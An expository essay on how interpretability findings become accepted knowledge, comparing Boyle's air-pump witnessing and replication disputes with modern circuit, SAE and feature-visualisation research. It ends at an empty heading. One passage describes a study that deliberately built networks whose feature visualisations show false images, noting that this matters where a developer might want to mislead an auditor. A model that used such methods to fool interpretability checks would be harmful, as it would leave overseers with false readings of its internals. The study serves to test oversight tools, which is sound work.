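# How interpretability claims become accepted knowledge in the research community

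## Virtual witnessing, replication and what counts as an accepted claim

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically, so the network's builders do not choose each one and cannot tell from reading them why the network answers as it does. Interpretability researchers have developed methods for examining networks' internals and use them to make specific claims, such as that a certain group of components in a language model tracks who is who in a sentence, or that a certain pattern of internal activity represents a particular city. Such claims may come to matter in practice, because a developer could cite them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated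 use.

Few readers can check an interpretability claim themselves, because checking takes access to the network, suitable hardware, working code and often weeks of skilled labour. Nearly everyone who believes the claim, including most researchers in the field, relies on a written report and on what other people have said about it. Historians and sociologists of science have studied how this kind of trust develops, and one of their best-known cases is Robert Boyle's air pump, built in the 1650s.

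### Boyle's air pump and its witnesses

In 1659 Robert Boyle, a rich natural philosopher, acquired a machine for pumping air out of a glass vessel. His assistant Robert Hooke had done most of the work on it, with help from the instrument maker Ralph Greatorex. The vessel, called the receiver, was a globe of about thirty quarts that stood on a brass cylinder with a leather-topped piston. The operator pulled the piston down with the tap between globe and cylinder open, and some of the globe's air spread into the cylinder. He then closed the tap, took out a small valve and pushed this air out into the room. Each round took more force than the last. Boyle described forty-three experiments with the pump in *New Experiments Physico-Mechanical* (1660) and explained them by the weight of the air and by what he called its spring, the tendency of squeezed air to push back.

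Boyle's air pump was unreliable and very expensive. In *Pump and Circumstance*, Shapin (1984) could trace only six or seven air pumps in the ten years after the invention, two of them uncertain. Most people with an opinion about the vacuum would never use one, so Boyle needed another way to get their agreement. The standard account of how he sought it is *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, Shapin and Schaffer's history of his quarrel with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

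*Seeing and Believing* (1985), the second chapter of that book, distinguishes three "technologies". The material technology was the pump. The literary technology was a way of writing that let absent readers know what the pump had done. The social technology was a set of conventions about how experimenters should argue and which claims they could treat as open to dispute. The three worked together. For instance, a good report helped others build pumps, and its tone showed readers how a proper experimenter behaved.

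Boyle wanted people to agree on "matters of fact", such as that the water in a tube fell when someone worked the pump. He thought people could have only probable opinions about causes, and he left a visible gap on the page between his account of an experiment and his remarks on what it meant. A result that only one person had seen did not yet count as a matter of fact. Boyle compared this to a murder trial, where one witness was too few to convict but two were ordinarily enough.

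Boyle ran the pump in front of witnesses, and for important trials he named them, among them the Oxford professors Wallis, Ward and Wren. At the Royal Society, the new scientific society in London, Hooke drew up a procedure by which those present would sign the record. Boyle also wrote up his trials as instructions, several of them as letters to his nephews, hoping that readers would repeat them. Shapin considers virtual witnessing far more important than either method. This means writing a report so detailed that readers can picture the experiment and no longer feel a need to see it or repeat it, which allows an unlimited number of people to become witnesses.

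Boyle worked hard to make his readers virtual witnesses. His engravings show one particular pump, with shadows and cut-away parts, though a simple diagram would have been cheaper, and one plate includes a dead mouse lying in the receiver. He apologised for his long sentences but defended them as a way to include all the circumstances at once. He reported failures and leaks, which reassured beginners and suggested that he was hiding nothing. He hedged whenever he spoke of causes. All this gave readers reasons to trust Boyle, but it was not evidence that he had the physics right. Shapin also cautions that no report can list every circumstance that might affect an experiment, so even an author who gives a lot of detail is choosing what to include.

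Hobbes criticized the experimenters in a dialogue of 1661. Their spokesman explains that about fifty men meet every week at Gresham College in London. Hobbes asks why there are only fifty, and whether anyone who wishes may come and give an opinion. The spokesman admits that the place is not public. Hobbes concludes that it has a master who decides who gets in, and that the rest of the members believe certain men among them. Opening the meetings to everyone would not have satisfied him either. Unless all the members watched the same trial at the same moment, they were relying on each other's word, as readers of history do. He also argued that air would slip into the pump between the leather and the brass, so the receiver was always full, and he could explain the results without any vacuum.

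The experimenters kept Hobbes out of their discussions. Yet Shapin and Schaffer observe that English and Dutch pump redesigns in the following years dealt with exactly the leaks he had listed.

### Huygens's water and the experimenter's regress

Virtual witnessing persuaded people, but according to Shapin and Schaffer, nobody built a version of Boyle's pump from the text alone. Otto von Guericke in Germany and the Accademia del Cimento in Florence had the full description, but neither built one. In the late 1660s Boyle admitted that he had heard of only one or two other working pumps, and in the 1670s he wrote that anyone who tried to repeat his experiments would "find it no easy task".

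The Dutch natural philosopher Christiaan Huygens made the one sustained attempt. He saw the experiments at a meeting in London in April 1661 and had his own pump running by the end of November. To test it, he repeated one of Boyle's trials. He filled a tube with water, stood it upside down in a dish of water inside the receiver, and pumped. Air pressure normally holds the water up in such a tube, so the water should sink if the pump removes the air. It sank to the level of the water in the dish, and Huygens concluded that his receiver was empty. By then he was claiming to remove 99 per cent of the air.

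But small bubbles in the water bothered Huygens, since they might be a sign of leakage. In December he left the water under the pump for many hours until it stopped giving off bubbles, and tried again. This time the water stayed up, however long he pumped. Historians call this effect anomalous suspension. Huygens took it as the mark of a really good pump. He explained it by proposing a new, subtler fluid whose pressure had pushed the water down in the ordinary trials.

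Boyle answered that the pump in Holland had not removed enough air, and that Huygens should put a gauge in the receiver. Huygens replied that he had done the trial more than thirty times and had used small bladders as gauges. Neither of the two English pumps produced the effect. The Royal Society's pump was so often out of order that its failures proved little, and Robert Moray, who handled the correspondence, wondered whether London water was different from Dutch water. The disagreement remained unresolved for over a year. In the summer of 1663 Huygens came to London and worked on the pump with Hooke, and in July the water stayed up. The English then accepted that the effect occurred, though Boyle still suspected that leftover air was the cause.

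The sociologist Harry Collins calls the problem these men faced the experimenter's regress. Experimenters judge a pump by whether it gives the right results, but they need a good pump to know which results are right. If the water stays up in Holland and falls in London, either result can be used as evidence that the other pump is faulty, and neither the pumps nor their results can settle which one is. Collins studied the same problem in the search for gravitational waves, where physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should register anything at all.

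Much later the physicist Michael Nauenberg repeated the trials with a modern pump and a pressure gauge. His paper *Solution to the Long Standing Puzzle of Huygens’ “Anomalous Suspension”* concludes that the two sides had been doing different experiments. Ordinary water contains dissolved air, which comes out as bubbles when the pressure drops, collects at the top of the tube and pushes the water down. Nauenberg's column of tap water began to fall while the pressure in the receiver was still more than ten times what was needed to support its weight. A column of partly purged water stayed up until the pressure was much lower. When he put a tube of tap water and a tube of boiled water under the same receiver, only the tap water fell. Huygens had removed the dissolved air, and his pump was too weak to lower the pressure enough for the purged water to fall. Nauenberg calculates that holding up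 four feet of airless water takes at least 15 per cent of normal air pressure.

That is far from the 1 per cent Huygens thought he had left. His pump passed Boyle's test for a reason that had little to do with how empty the receiver was. Nauenberg's column was only about fifteen centimetres high, so his account of the four-foot tube is partly inference. A detail in Shapin and Schaffer is consistent with it, though. By early 1663 Boyle had a pump at Oxford that emptied the receiver almost completely, going by its mercury gauge, and the water never stayed up in that pump.

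Nauenberg presents his result as an answer to Shapin and Schaffer's closing thesis, that people and not reality are responsible for what we know. He is right that the puzzle had a physical solution that one could find by varying one condition at a time and reading a gauge that nobody disputed. But this does not show that Shapin and Schaffer misdescribed the 1660s. The London trials of 1663 still had no gauge that satisfied Boyle, and the English changed their minds because Huygens was in the room.

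The episode is also a reason not to read too much into a failed replication. *Between People and Paper*, a study of how a neuroscience laboratory's journal club reads research articles, makes this point about the current concern over psychology experiments that do not replicate. It notes that the air-pump findings were still accepted as facts through years of failed replications, and that many of the failures had to do with skills the written account could not pass on.

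### The objects and methods of interpretability

In interpretability, software plays the role of the pump, and one example introduces most of it. A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a reasonably good one continues with "Mary". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mention a well-known 2023 explanation by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced this behaviour to a group of interacting attention heads. These are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Wang's team studied GPT-2 small, a model anyone can download.

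As the model processes the sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word, and these numbers are the model's activity. A feature is a direction in this activity, or a single unit, that researchers take to stand for a concept, here perhaps "a name that has already appeared". A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one task. Roughly, in the Mary example, some heads detect that John occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

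Features are hard to find because single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features from a very large set. On the Mary sentence, it might show a few dozen active features, one of which also responds to repeated names in other texts. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is similar, but it imitates the computation the layers perform as well as the activity they produce. Researchers can use its features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. For the Mary sentence, the graph might show arrows from a "John is repeated" feature and a "Mary" feature to the final word.

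None of these tools is guaranteed to find the model's own parts. Hu and colleagues point out that SAE features are not the only possible way to divide up the model's activity. Independently trained SAEs may learn different individual features even where the larger subspaces those features occupy match.

A probe tests whether a piece of activity contains certain information, whereas other methods test what the activity does. The probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activity, for instance whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for the model's behaviour.

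Researchers test whether the model uses something by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, such as that of the heads that copy "Mary", and check whether the model still gives the right name. In activation patching, they copy activity from one run into another. Suppose the prompt in a second run ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer is John instead of Mary. If copying one head's activity from this run into the original run shifts the answer from Mary towards John, that head was carrying information that distinguishes the two people. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activity, such as one for "John", and check whether the model names John instead of Mary.

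Interventions also have problems. After researchers ablate some heads, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect does not show that the heads did nothing. The result of patching can depend on how researchers alter the second sentence and how they score the answer. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with zebra finches, whose song breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing has this effect because it also disrupts the circuits downstream. More generally, an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Researchers want to establish an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the computation the model performs, but no single method here measures it directly.

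Collins's circle is easy to see in interpretability research. Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features make sense to people, then trust the features because a good SAE found them. Tests on networks where the investigators already know the answer are the counterpart to the gauge Boyle requested.

### Three ways of repeating a result

Suppose a team reports that removing five particular heads from GPT-2 small makes it fail on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Other people can repeat this in ways that show quite different things. Research fields use the words for these kinds of repetition inconsistently, so it helps to define them.

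In a reproduction, someone runs the original code on the original model and data and gets the same result, such as the same drop in accuracy. This rules out a typing error in the article and some kinds of dishonesty, but not a mistake in the code, because rerunning the code repeats the mistake.

A replication tests the same claim with a new implementation, new data or a new team. A second group might write its own code for removing the heads and test it on new sentences, with different names in different places. Agreement then counts for more, because the same bug or lucky choice of sentences is unlikely to occur twice. If the groups disagree, they are roughly in the position of Huygens and Boyle, because the error may be in the second group's work.

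A generalisation test checks whether a claim holds beyond the models, training runs or tasks of the original study. For example, researchers might test whether a larger model solves such sentences in the same way, or whether GPT-2 small does when retrained from a different random start. They first have to decide what "the same" means. The five heads have no exact counterparts in another network, so the claim can only generalise as a more abstract one about the steps of the method. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the steps stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried them out changed. A negative result narrows the original claim but does not show that it was false of the model the team studied.

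### From conjecture to fact

Whether a community has accepted a claim is a separate question from whether anyone has tested it well, and one can study it by looking at how people write. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar did this in *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of a hormone laboratory in California. They sorted scientific statements into five types, which the Mary example can illustrate:

1. A conjecture. "Perhaps the model keeps track of repeated names."
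2. A tentative claim that draws attention to its evidence. "Early results suggest that certain heads track repeated names, though more tests are necessary."
3. A claim with its author attached. "Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small finds the recipient by a circuit of attention heads."
4. A plain statement, as in a textbook. "GPT-2 small finds the recipient by a circuit of attention heads."
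5. Something so familiar that nobody inside the field bothers to say it.

A claim gains standing as writers drop its qualifications and the names of the researchers who made it. Restoring them lowers its standing even without an argument against the claim, as would happen if someone wrote "the circuit that Wang and colleagues believed they had found."

The most visible sign of acceptance is uncritical citation, where later articles mention a claim in passing without testing it or noting its limits. A stronger sign is that researchers use the claim to test other work. When the inventor of a new circuit-finding program checks whether it recovers the heads from 2023, those heads are the standard for judging the program. Teaching exercises can show acceptance in a similar way. If a course asks students to rediscover the circuit and a student fails, everyone assumes that the student made a mistake.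 In both cases, people have stepped out of Collins's circle by agreeing to treat one result as right.

Citation, use as a benchmark and use in teaching are signs only that a claim has been accepted, and each can happen for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. Authors copy references from one another. A result may become a benchmark because the model is small and the code runs easily. Teachers like examples that can be covered in an afternoon.

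### What carries over from Boyle's setting

The largest difference between a pump and a network is that a network can be copied exactly, because it consists of a file of parameters and a program to run it. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, a student on another continent can study the same network as the original team, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. The student doesn't have to travel, as Huygens did, or worry about the local water, as Moray did. Authors can also publish their code, which conveys much of what Boyle's readers could not get from prose.

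Interpretability experiments still require judgement and skill, even without a leaking air pump. Researchers have to choose the sentences, the measure of success and the settings for training an SAE, and an article will give only some of the reasons for those choices. The literary technology has grown stronger. Articles in the online journal Distill and in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles on the insides of language models, include figures that readers can operate themselves, which offer much more than an engraving of a dead mouse in an air pump.

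Hobbes's complaint applies most directly to closed models, whose developers withhold the parameters. Many of the most studied networks are closed. Only the developer's staff and the people they choose to admit can look inside, so the developer is a master in Hobbes's sense. In one respect outsiders are worse off than Huygens, who could build a second pump and use it to challenge the original findings. Without the parameters, outsiders can neither reproduce a finding about the inside of a closed model nor replicate it on that model. They can only test the same claim on a different, open model. This tests whether the claim generalises, and if the claim fails there, the developer can reply that the two models differ.

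## Interactive articles as evidence

Readers of an interactive article can choose some of what they see, whereas every reader of Boyle's book saw the one view of the pump that his engraver chose. In a typical interactive article about a language model, a diagram shows the features behind one answer, and readers can point at a feature to see what activates it. A web page can hold thousands of examples, while a printed paper has room for only a handful picked by its authors, so readers of the web page can scroll past the best examples or look up a feature not mentioned in the text. Some pages also let readers change the input, for instance by altering the radius of a drawn curve to see whether a "curve" neuron responds less.

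Interactive articles make it harder for authors to rely on a few flattering cases, though readers still see only material that the authors prepared. The format also makes ideas easier to take in. *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020) lists five strengths of the medium, all of which would help a wrong explanation as much as a right one: it connects people with data, makes systems playful, prompts self-reflection, personalises reading and reduces mental effort.

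### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

The machine-learning journal Distill launched in March 2017 as a scholarly venue for interactive articles. The launch announcement, Y Combinator's *Distill*, described an ideal article in which readers could work directly with a model and change it. By 2018, several articles came with notebooks, web pages where readers could run the code behind a figure without installing anything. Distill (2018) reported that over 6,000 people had opened one, about 3 per cent of the readers of those articles.

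Distill was peer reviewed. Under its submission rules, an editor judged whether an article suited the journal and then brought in outside reviewers. Editors could not handle their own papers. The reviewers assessed how well the article communicated and its scientific integrity, including whether the authors were open about weaknesses. The reviews took place on the code-hosting site GitHub and became public when the article did. Readers could raise objections there afterwards, and Distill might show a serious one in the article's margin if the author did not address it.

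In March 2020 the journal Distill opened the Circuits thread, a growing collection of short articles about individual neurons and the connections between them, with invited comments from experts. Distill described the contents as "early stage exploratory research" and used a lighter procedure than usual for accepting them. The thread's previous authors decided what to add, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed.

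Distill stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Its volunteer editors said they were burnt out, having often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article (Distill, 2021). They had to coach authors and then accept or reject their articles. They also wrote a good share of the articles themselves. Critics saw this as self-promotion, so the editors had held back several of their own. They no longer believed that a journal's name made institutions take interactive work more seriously. They granted that journal review can protect against results that don't reproduce, but were unsure how many errors it catches. They thought most authors would do better to ask colleagues for feedback and then publish their work themselves.

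Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which began in December 2021, works much like this. The company publishes its own team's research on language models on its own site, and the thread's index links to the Distill thread as the work it builds on. Chris Olah, who helped draft the hiatus notice, is an author of many of the articles. The articles have no independent editor, although outside researchers have commented on some of them. The thread includes both long papers and informal notes. Kauvar (2025), a note in *Circuits Updates*, opens with a request that readers treat the results like those a colleague might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting. But a note of this kind can present an attribution graph just as a long paper does, and people who find the graph through a link or a talk may never see that caveat.

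### The curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), the fullest early example of an interactive article, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues argue that ten neurons in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, each detect curves of a particular orientation. They chose curves as a test case because researchers disagreed about whether neurons represent meaningful features at all, and they hoped to convince sceptics that neurons represent at least one.

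*Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, divides the claim that certain neurons detect curves into four narrower claims. The first, causality, is that the neurons respond to the curve itself and not to something that tends to accompany curves. The second, generality, is that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third, purity, is that they have no important second function. The fourth, family, is that together they cover all orientations. The evidence comes from this article and its sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021).

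| Evidence | Result | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation: start from noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron fires as strongly as possible | Always a curve, even when the authors rewarded variety | Look at the images for each neuron, or generate new ones |
| Photographs sampled from every level of activation | Clear curves at the top, flawed ones lower down, mostly straight lines or no arcs near zero | Look for photographs that break the pattern |
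| Attribution: trace a response to the neurons in the layer below | Curves in the photographs caused the responses | Click to switch between each photograph and the traced cause |
| Labelling of over 800 photographs by one author, who could not see the activations | Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55 per cent of one neuron's average activation | Little, without labelling photographs afresh |
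| Photographs turned to different angles | As one neuron's response fades, another's rises | Look for orientations that no neuron covers |
| Drawn curves and angles | Strong responses to curves of the right orientation, whatever their colour | Compare neurons across a grid of shapes |
| A network whose weights the authors set by hand, following the method they had read from InceptionV1's weights | Responses close to those of the real neurons | Compare the two sets of responses side by side |

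The drawings and the handmade network are the strongest evidence, because either test could easily have failed. The drawings contained only a plain curve, and some raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Someone who had misunderstood the mechanism would be unlikely to build a network that behaves like the original, although the comparison used only artificial curves.

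The hand labels are weaker evidence. The neuron responded to many photographs in which the labeller, Nick Cammarata, had seen no curve. Attribution images then revealed subtle curves in many of these, and "Curve Detectors" suggests that the neuron was better than he was at spotting them. That may be right, since he reported afterimages from staring at so many curves. But the labels were meant to test the neuron, and using the network's own activity to settle disagreements in the neuron's favour comes close to Collins's regress.

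*Curve Detectors* (2020) also reported results that complicated its claim that ten neurons form a family detecting curves at different orientations. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and the ten neurons left gaps in the range of orientations. Neurons that responded to two orientations at once partly filled these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. The original claim was therefore incomplete, and the later work extended it without overturning it.

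The project took the team months instead of the week they had expected. They still concluded that people can usually tell at a glance what a family of neurons does, because feature visualisations and example photographs together are strong evidence. Most readers of interactive articles have to rely on such glances, so it matters how reliable they are.

### Experiments on feature visualisation

The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used image networks, so they are dated relative to current models. They are still the most direct tests of whether such pictures inform the people who look at them.

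In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well ten people could predict what activates units in InceptionV1. Each participant saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images from feature visualisation. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople.

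This experiment also gave some reassurance about cherry-picking. Participants did only slightly better on units that earlier researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the two photographs always came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible.

Researchers mostly want to explain how a network handles ordinary input, so it made sense to ask questions about photographs, even though this could be seen as giving photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Synthetic images were supposed to isolate the cause of a network's response. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two matters, whereas a synthetic image might contain only the eye.

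In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They covered a square patch of a photograph in one of two places and asked 323 online participants which version activated the unit more. People with no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people with synthetic images and 66 to 67 per cent for people with photographs or other alternatives. The synthetic images therefore helped a little, but only about as much as the alternatives did.

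The ranking from the first study also held in other networks. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. Photographs beat synthetic images in every network where they compared the two. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, because researchers had not agreed on a method. Scores with photographs were around 80 per cent, no better for newer and larger networks than for InceptionV1, and fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder.

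In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether a feature visualisation can give a false picture of what a unit responds to. They took one unit in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images generated during feature visualisation. The classifier silences the doughnut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal when it is a visualisation. The unit that combines the two signals therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The team could also give every unit in the last layer a false visualisation, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualisation with no loss of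 accuracy.

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce this circuit, so it matters most where a developer might want to mislead an auditor. To study ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity in an unaltered InceptionV1 when it was shown a class's visualisation and when it was shown photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity for a cat visualisation resembled the activity for cat photographs about as little as the activity for photographs of other things did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

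They also proved a theorem about how well someone can predict a unit's responses from its extremes. Suppose the response ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows only which image produces 0 and which produces 1. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Under the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any rule there is a possible unit with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image.

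The 82 per cent score shows that visualisations carry some information about a real network, and a theorem about guarantees does not show that they are usually misleading. This work does not refute the curve detectors either, because the comparison of cats covered only last-layer units and the curve claims also rest on photographs, drawings and a working copy. It does weaken one part of the case for curve detectors, the use of feature visualisation as proof of causality. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other methods such as example photographs.

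### Misreading the strongest examples

Examples from real data can mislead too, especially if a display shows only the strongest. For example, a neuron might respond to any arc, and more strongly to longer, clearer ones. Suppose researchers run it on 10,000 photographs. Fifty show clocks and score about 9.5 each, another 950 show plates, wheels and hats and score about 4.5, and the rest score zero. The top twenty examples would all be clocks, so a reasonable reader would conclude that the neuron detects clocks.

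Suppose 1,000 photographs activate a neuron, and the 50 that activate it most are all clocks. A reader who looked only at those 50 could mistake the neuron for a clock detector, even though they supply just 475 of its 4,750 points of total activation, a tenth. Looking at photographs from the middle of the activation range would help reveal the mistake, and so would testing the neuron on an arc drawn on a blank page. Curve detectors posed this risk because many of the photographs that most excite one of them are clocks. Cammarata and colleagues pointed this out and added attribution for that reason.

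In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a neuron that seemed to mean something different in each of four datasets. BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from the datasets through BERT and read the ones that most activated neuron 221. The’questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The passages from a Wikipedia-based dataset were historical statements that began with a date. The sentences from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set of sentences suggested a clear meaning on its own, and reading more examples from just one dataset might not have exposed the conflict.

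To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82 per cent of the sets that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), and 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. A convincing list of top examples was therefore no sign that a neuron was special. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

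Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction form a cluster with something in common, and it places each dataset in its own region, so the cluster changes with the dataset. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns. Some consistent meaning did exist, since within a single dataset the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily along a neuron's range for roughly a quarter of the word-neuron pairs tested. For 1.9 per cent of pairs, this held in all four datasets.

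They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly followed this advice. It drew examples from a large mixed collection of text and checked that each set of top examples came from at least two of the collection's sources. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

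Later work has also relied more on interventions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) let readers explore attribution graphs for language models. They also changed the activity of features and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally matched the broad outline of the graphs, with some deviations. Such tests are better evidence than a list of examples because a wrong label or a spurious arrow can make a prediction fail.

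### What the display leaves out

An attribution graph on the screen leaves out much of the full graph, though it looks complete. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their usual settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the diagram in the article simplifies them further by grouping features into boxes. Readers do not see the part of the explanation lost in pruning or how the diagram would change under other settings.

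The graph also describes a stand-in for the model. When the researchers replaced part of a small language model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next word stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. For any single prompt they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but they warn that the stand-in may still work differently inside from the model. The method does not explain why a model's attention heads move information from one word to another. In one example the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly through attention. Someone who only explored the figure could easily conclude that it hardly matters.

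Articles can also omit the settings used for interventions. Anthropic's article on how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes leaves out its steering strengths. Kauvar's lesser-known note, on a feature linked to speaking as a small child, does give the strength, 3x, at which the same model answered that it was five years old. Readers also cannot tell from a published graph how many other graphs the researchers discarded because they made no sense.

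A doubtful reader could download InceptionV1 and test it on new curves. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can explore only the prompts that Anthropic chose to publish. But Ameisen and colleagues shared advice on training the transcoder, details of the pruning and the code for the interface, which can help others build similar graphs for an open-weight model.

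## Comments and replications published alongside the article

Authors who want outside checks can send a draft to other researchers for comment or replication and publish the replies with the article. In interpretability, the practice goes back to an experiment at the journal Distill. In 2019, Distill invited researchers to respond to "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", a paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues about tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas's team had argued that these changes exploit real patterns in the data that people cannot see. Distill published six responses, some with new experiments, together with the team's replies as a discussion article. Preetum Nakkiran, for instance, made adversarial images that exploited no such pattern and came only from faults in the classifier. The team agreed that such images exist, but replied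 that their thesis only required the other kind to exist as well.

### Toy Models of Superposition

At Anthropic, the authors themselves invited comments and replications. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why single units in a network so often respond to several unrelated things. They proposed that networks use what they call superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. The drawback is that each active feature makes some others look slightly active. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

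They demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network takes a list x of n made-up features, compresses it into m numbers, and tries to recover the original list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training sets the matrix W and the offsets b, and the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, networks of the same size stored more than five, but only if they had the ReLU.

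The article includes comments from outside researchers, several of whom had already discussed the early results with the team. Five of the comments report replications:

- Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replicated every plot in the sections on the basic results and on phase changes (the sharp transitions between storing a feature and dropping it), and one plot on the geometry of the features.
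- Tom McGrath of DeepMind repeated the experiments in the same two sections.
- Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots for the basic results, the geometry and the sudden jumps during training, "with very little fuss".
- Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute replicated some of the main basic graphs, and his plots from very small networks fitted the account of the geometry.
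- Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at Tübingen, repeated the basic results and a whole later section, with identical findings.

According to Elhage and colleagues, the replicators wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. By contrast, nobody managed to build Boyle's pump from his text.

Two of the replicators also found something new. Sachan's phase diagrams looked quite different when he replaced the ReLU with other functions. McGrath solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without offsets, by rewriting the ReLU as a limit on the region over which he integrated the error. His solution contained a phase that the original team had missed. When both features are important and not very sparse, the network can represent them in the same direction, with both weights near 1/√2, which makes them indistinguishable. The team replied that they had not realised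 this could happen with uncorrelated features.

In reply to Wu and Mossing, the original team wrote that the replication made them more confident that their surprising findings did not come from a quirk or bug in their own code. Five separate implementations are good evidence for that. But all five groups studied toy networks, and the article itself says it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. In another comment, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described making artificial data from known features and recovering those features almost perfectly with a sparse autoencoder, but their results were inconclusive when they tried the method on a small language model.

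A later comment by Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, describes a test that the wider theory, that features are directions, could have failed. Other researchers had trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and found that a probe could read the position of the pieces from the network's activity only if the probe was nonlinear, which counted against the theory. Chris Olah, one of the *Toy Models* team, suggested that a linear probe might work with a different choice of features. Nanda found that it did, because the network represented the pieces as "my colour" and "the opponent's colour", whereas the earlier probes had looked for black and white.

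Nanda also replicated Anthropic's 2023 dictionary-learning paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer language model. He trained autoencoders on a different one-layer model, found interpretable features, and released the autoencoders with a tutorial. He also reported that, oddly, a large group of features were almost never active and all pointed in nearly the same direction.

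### The Jacobian lens

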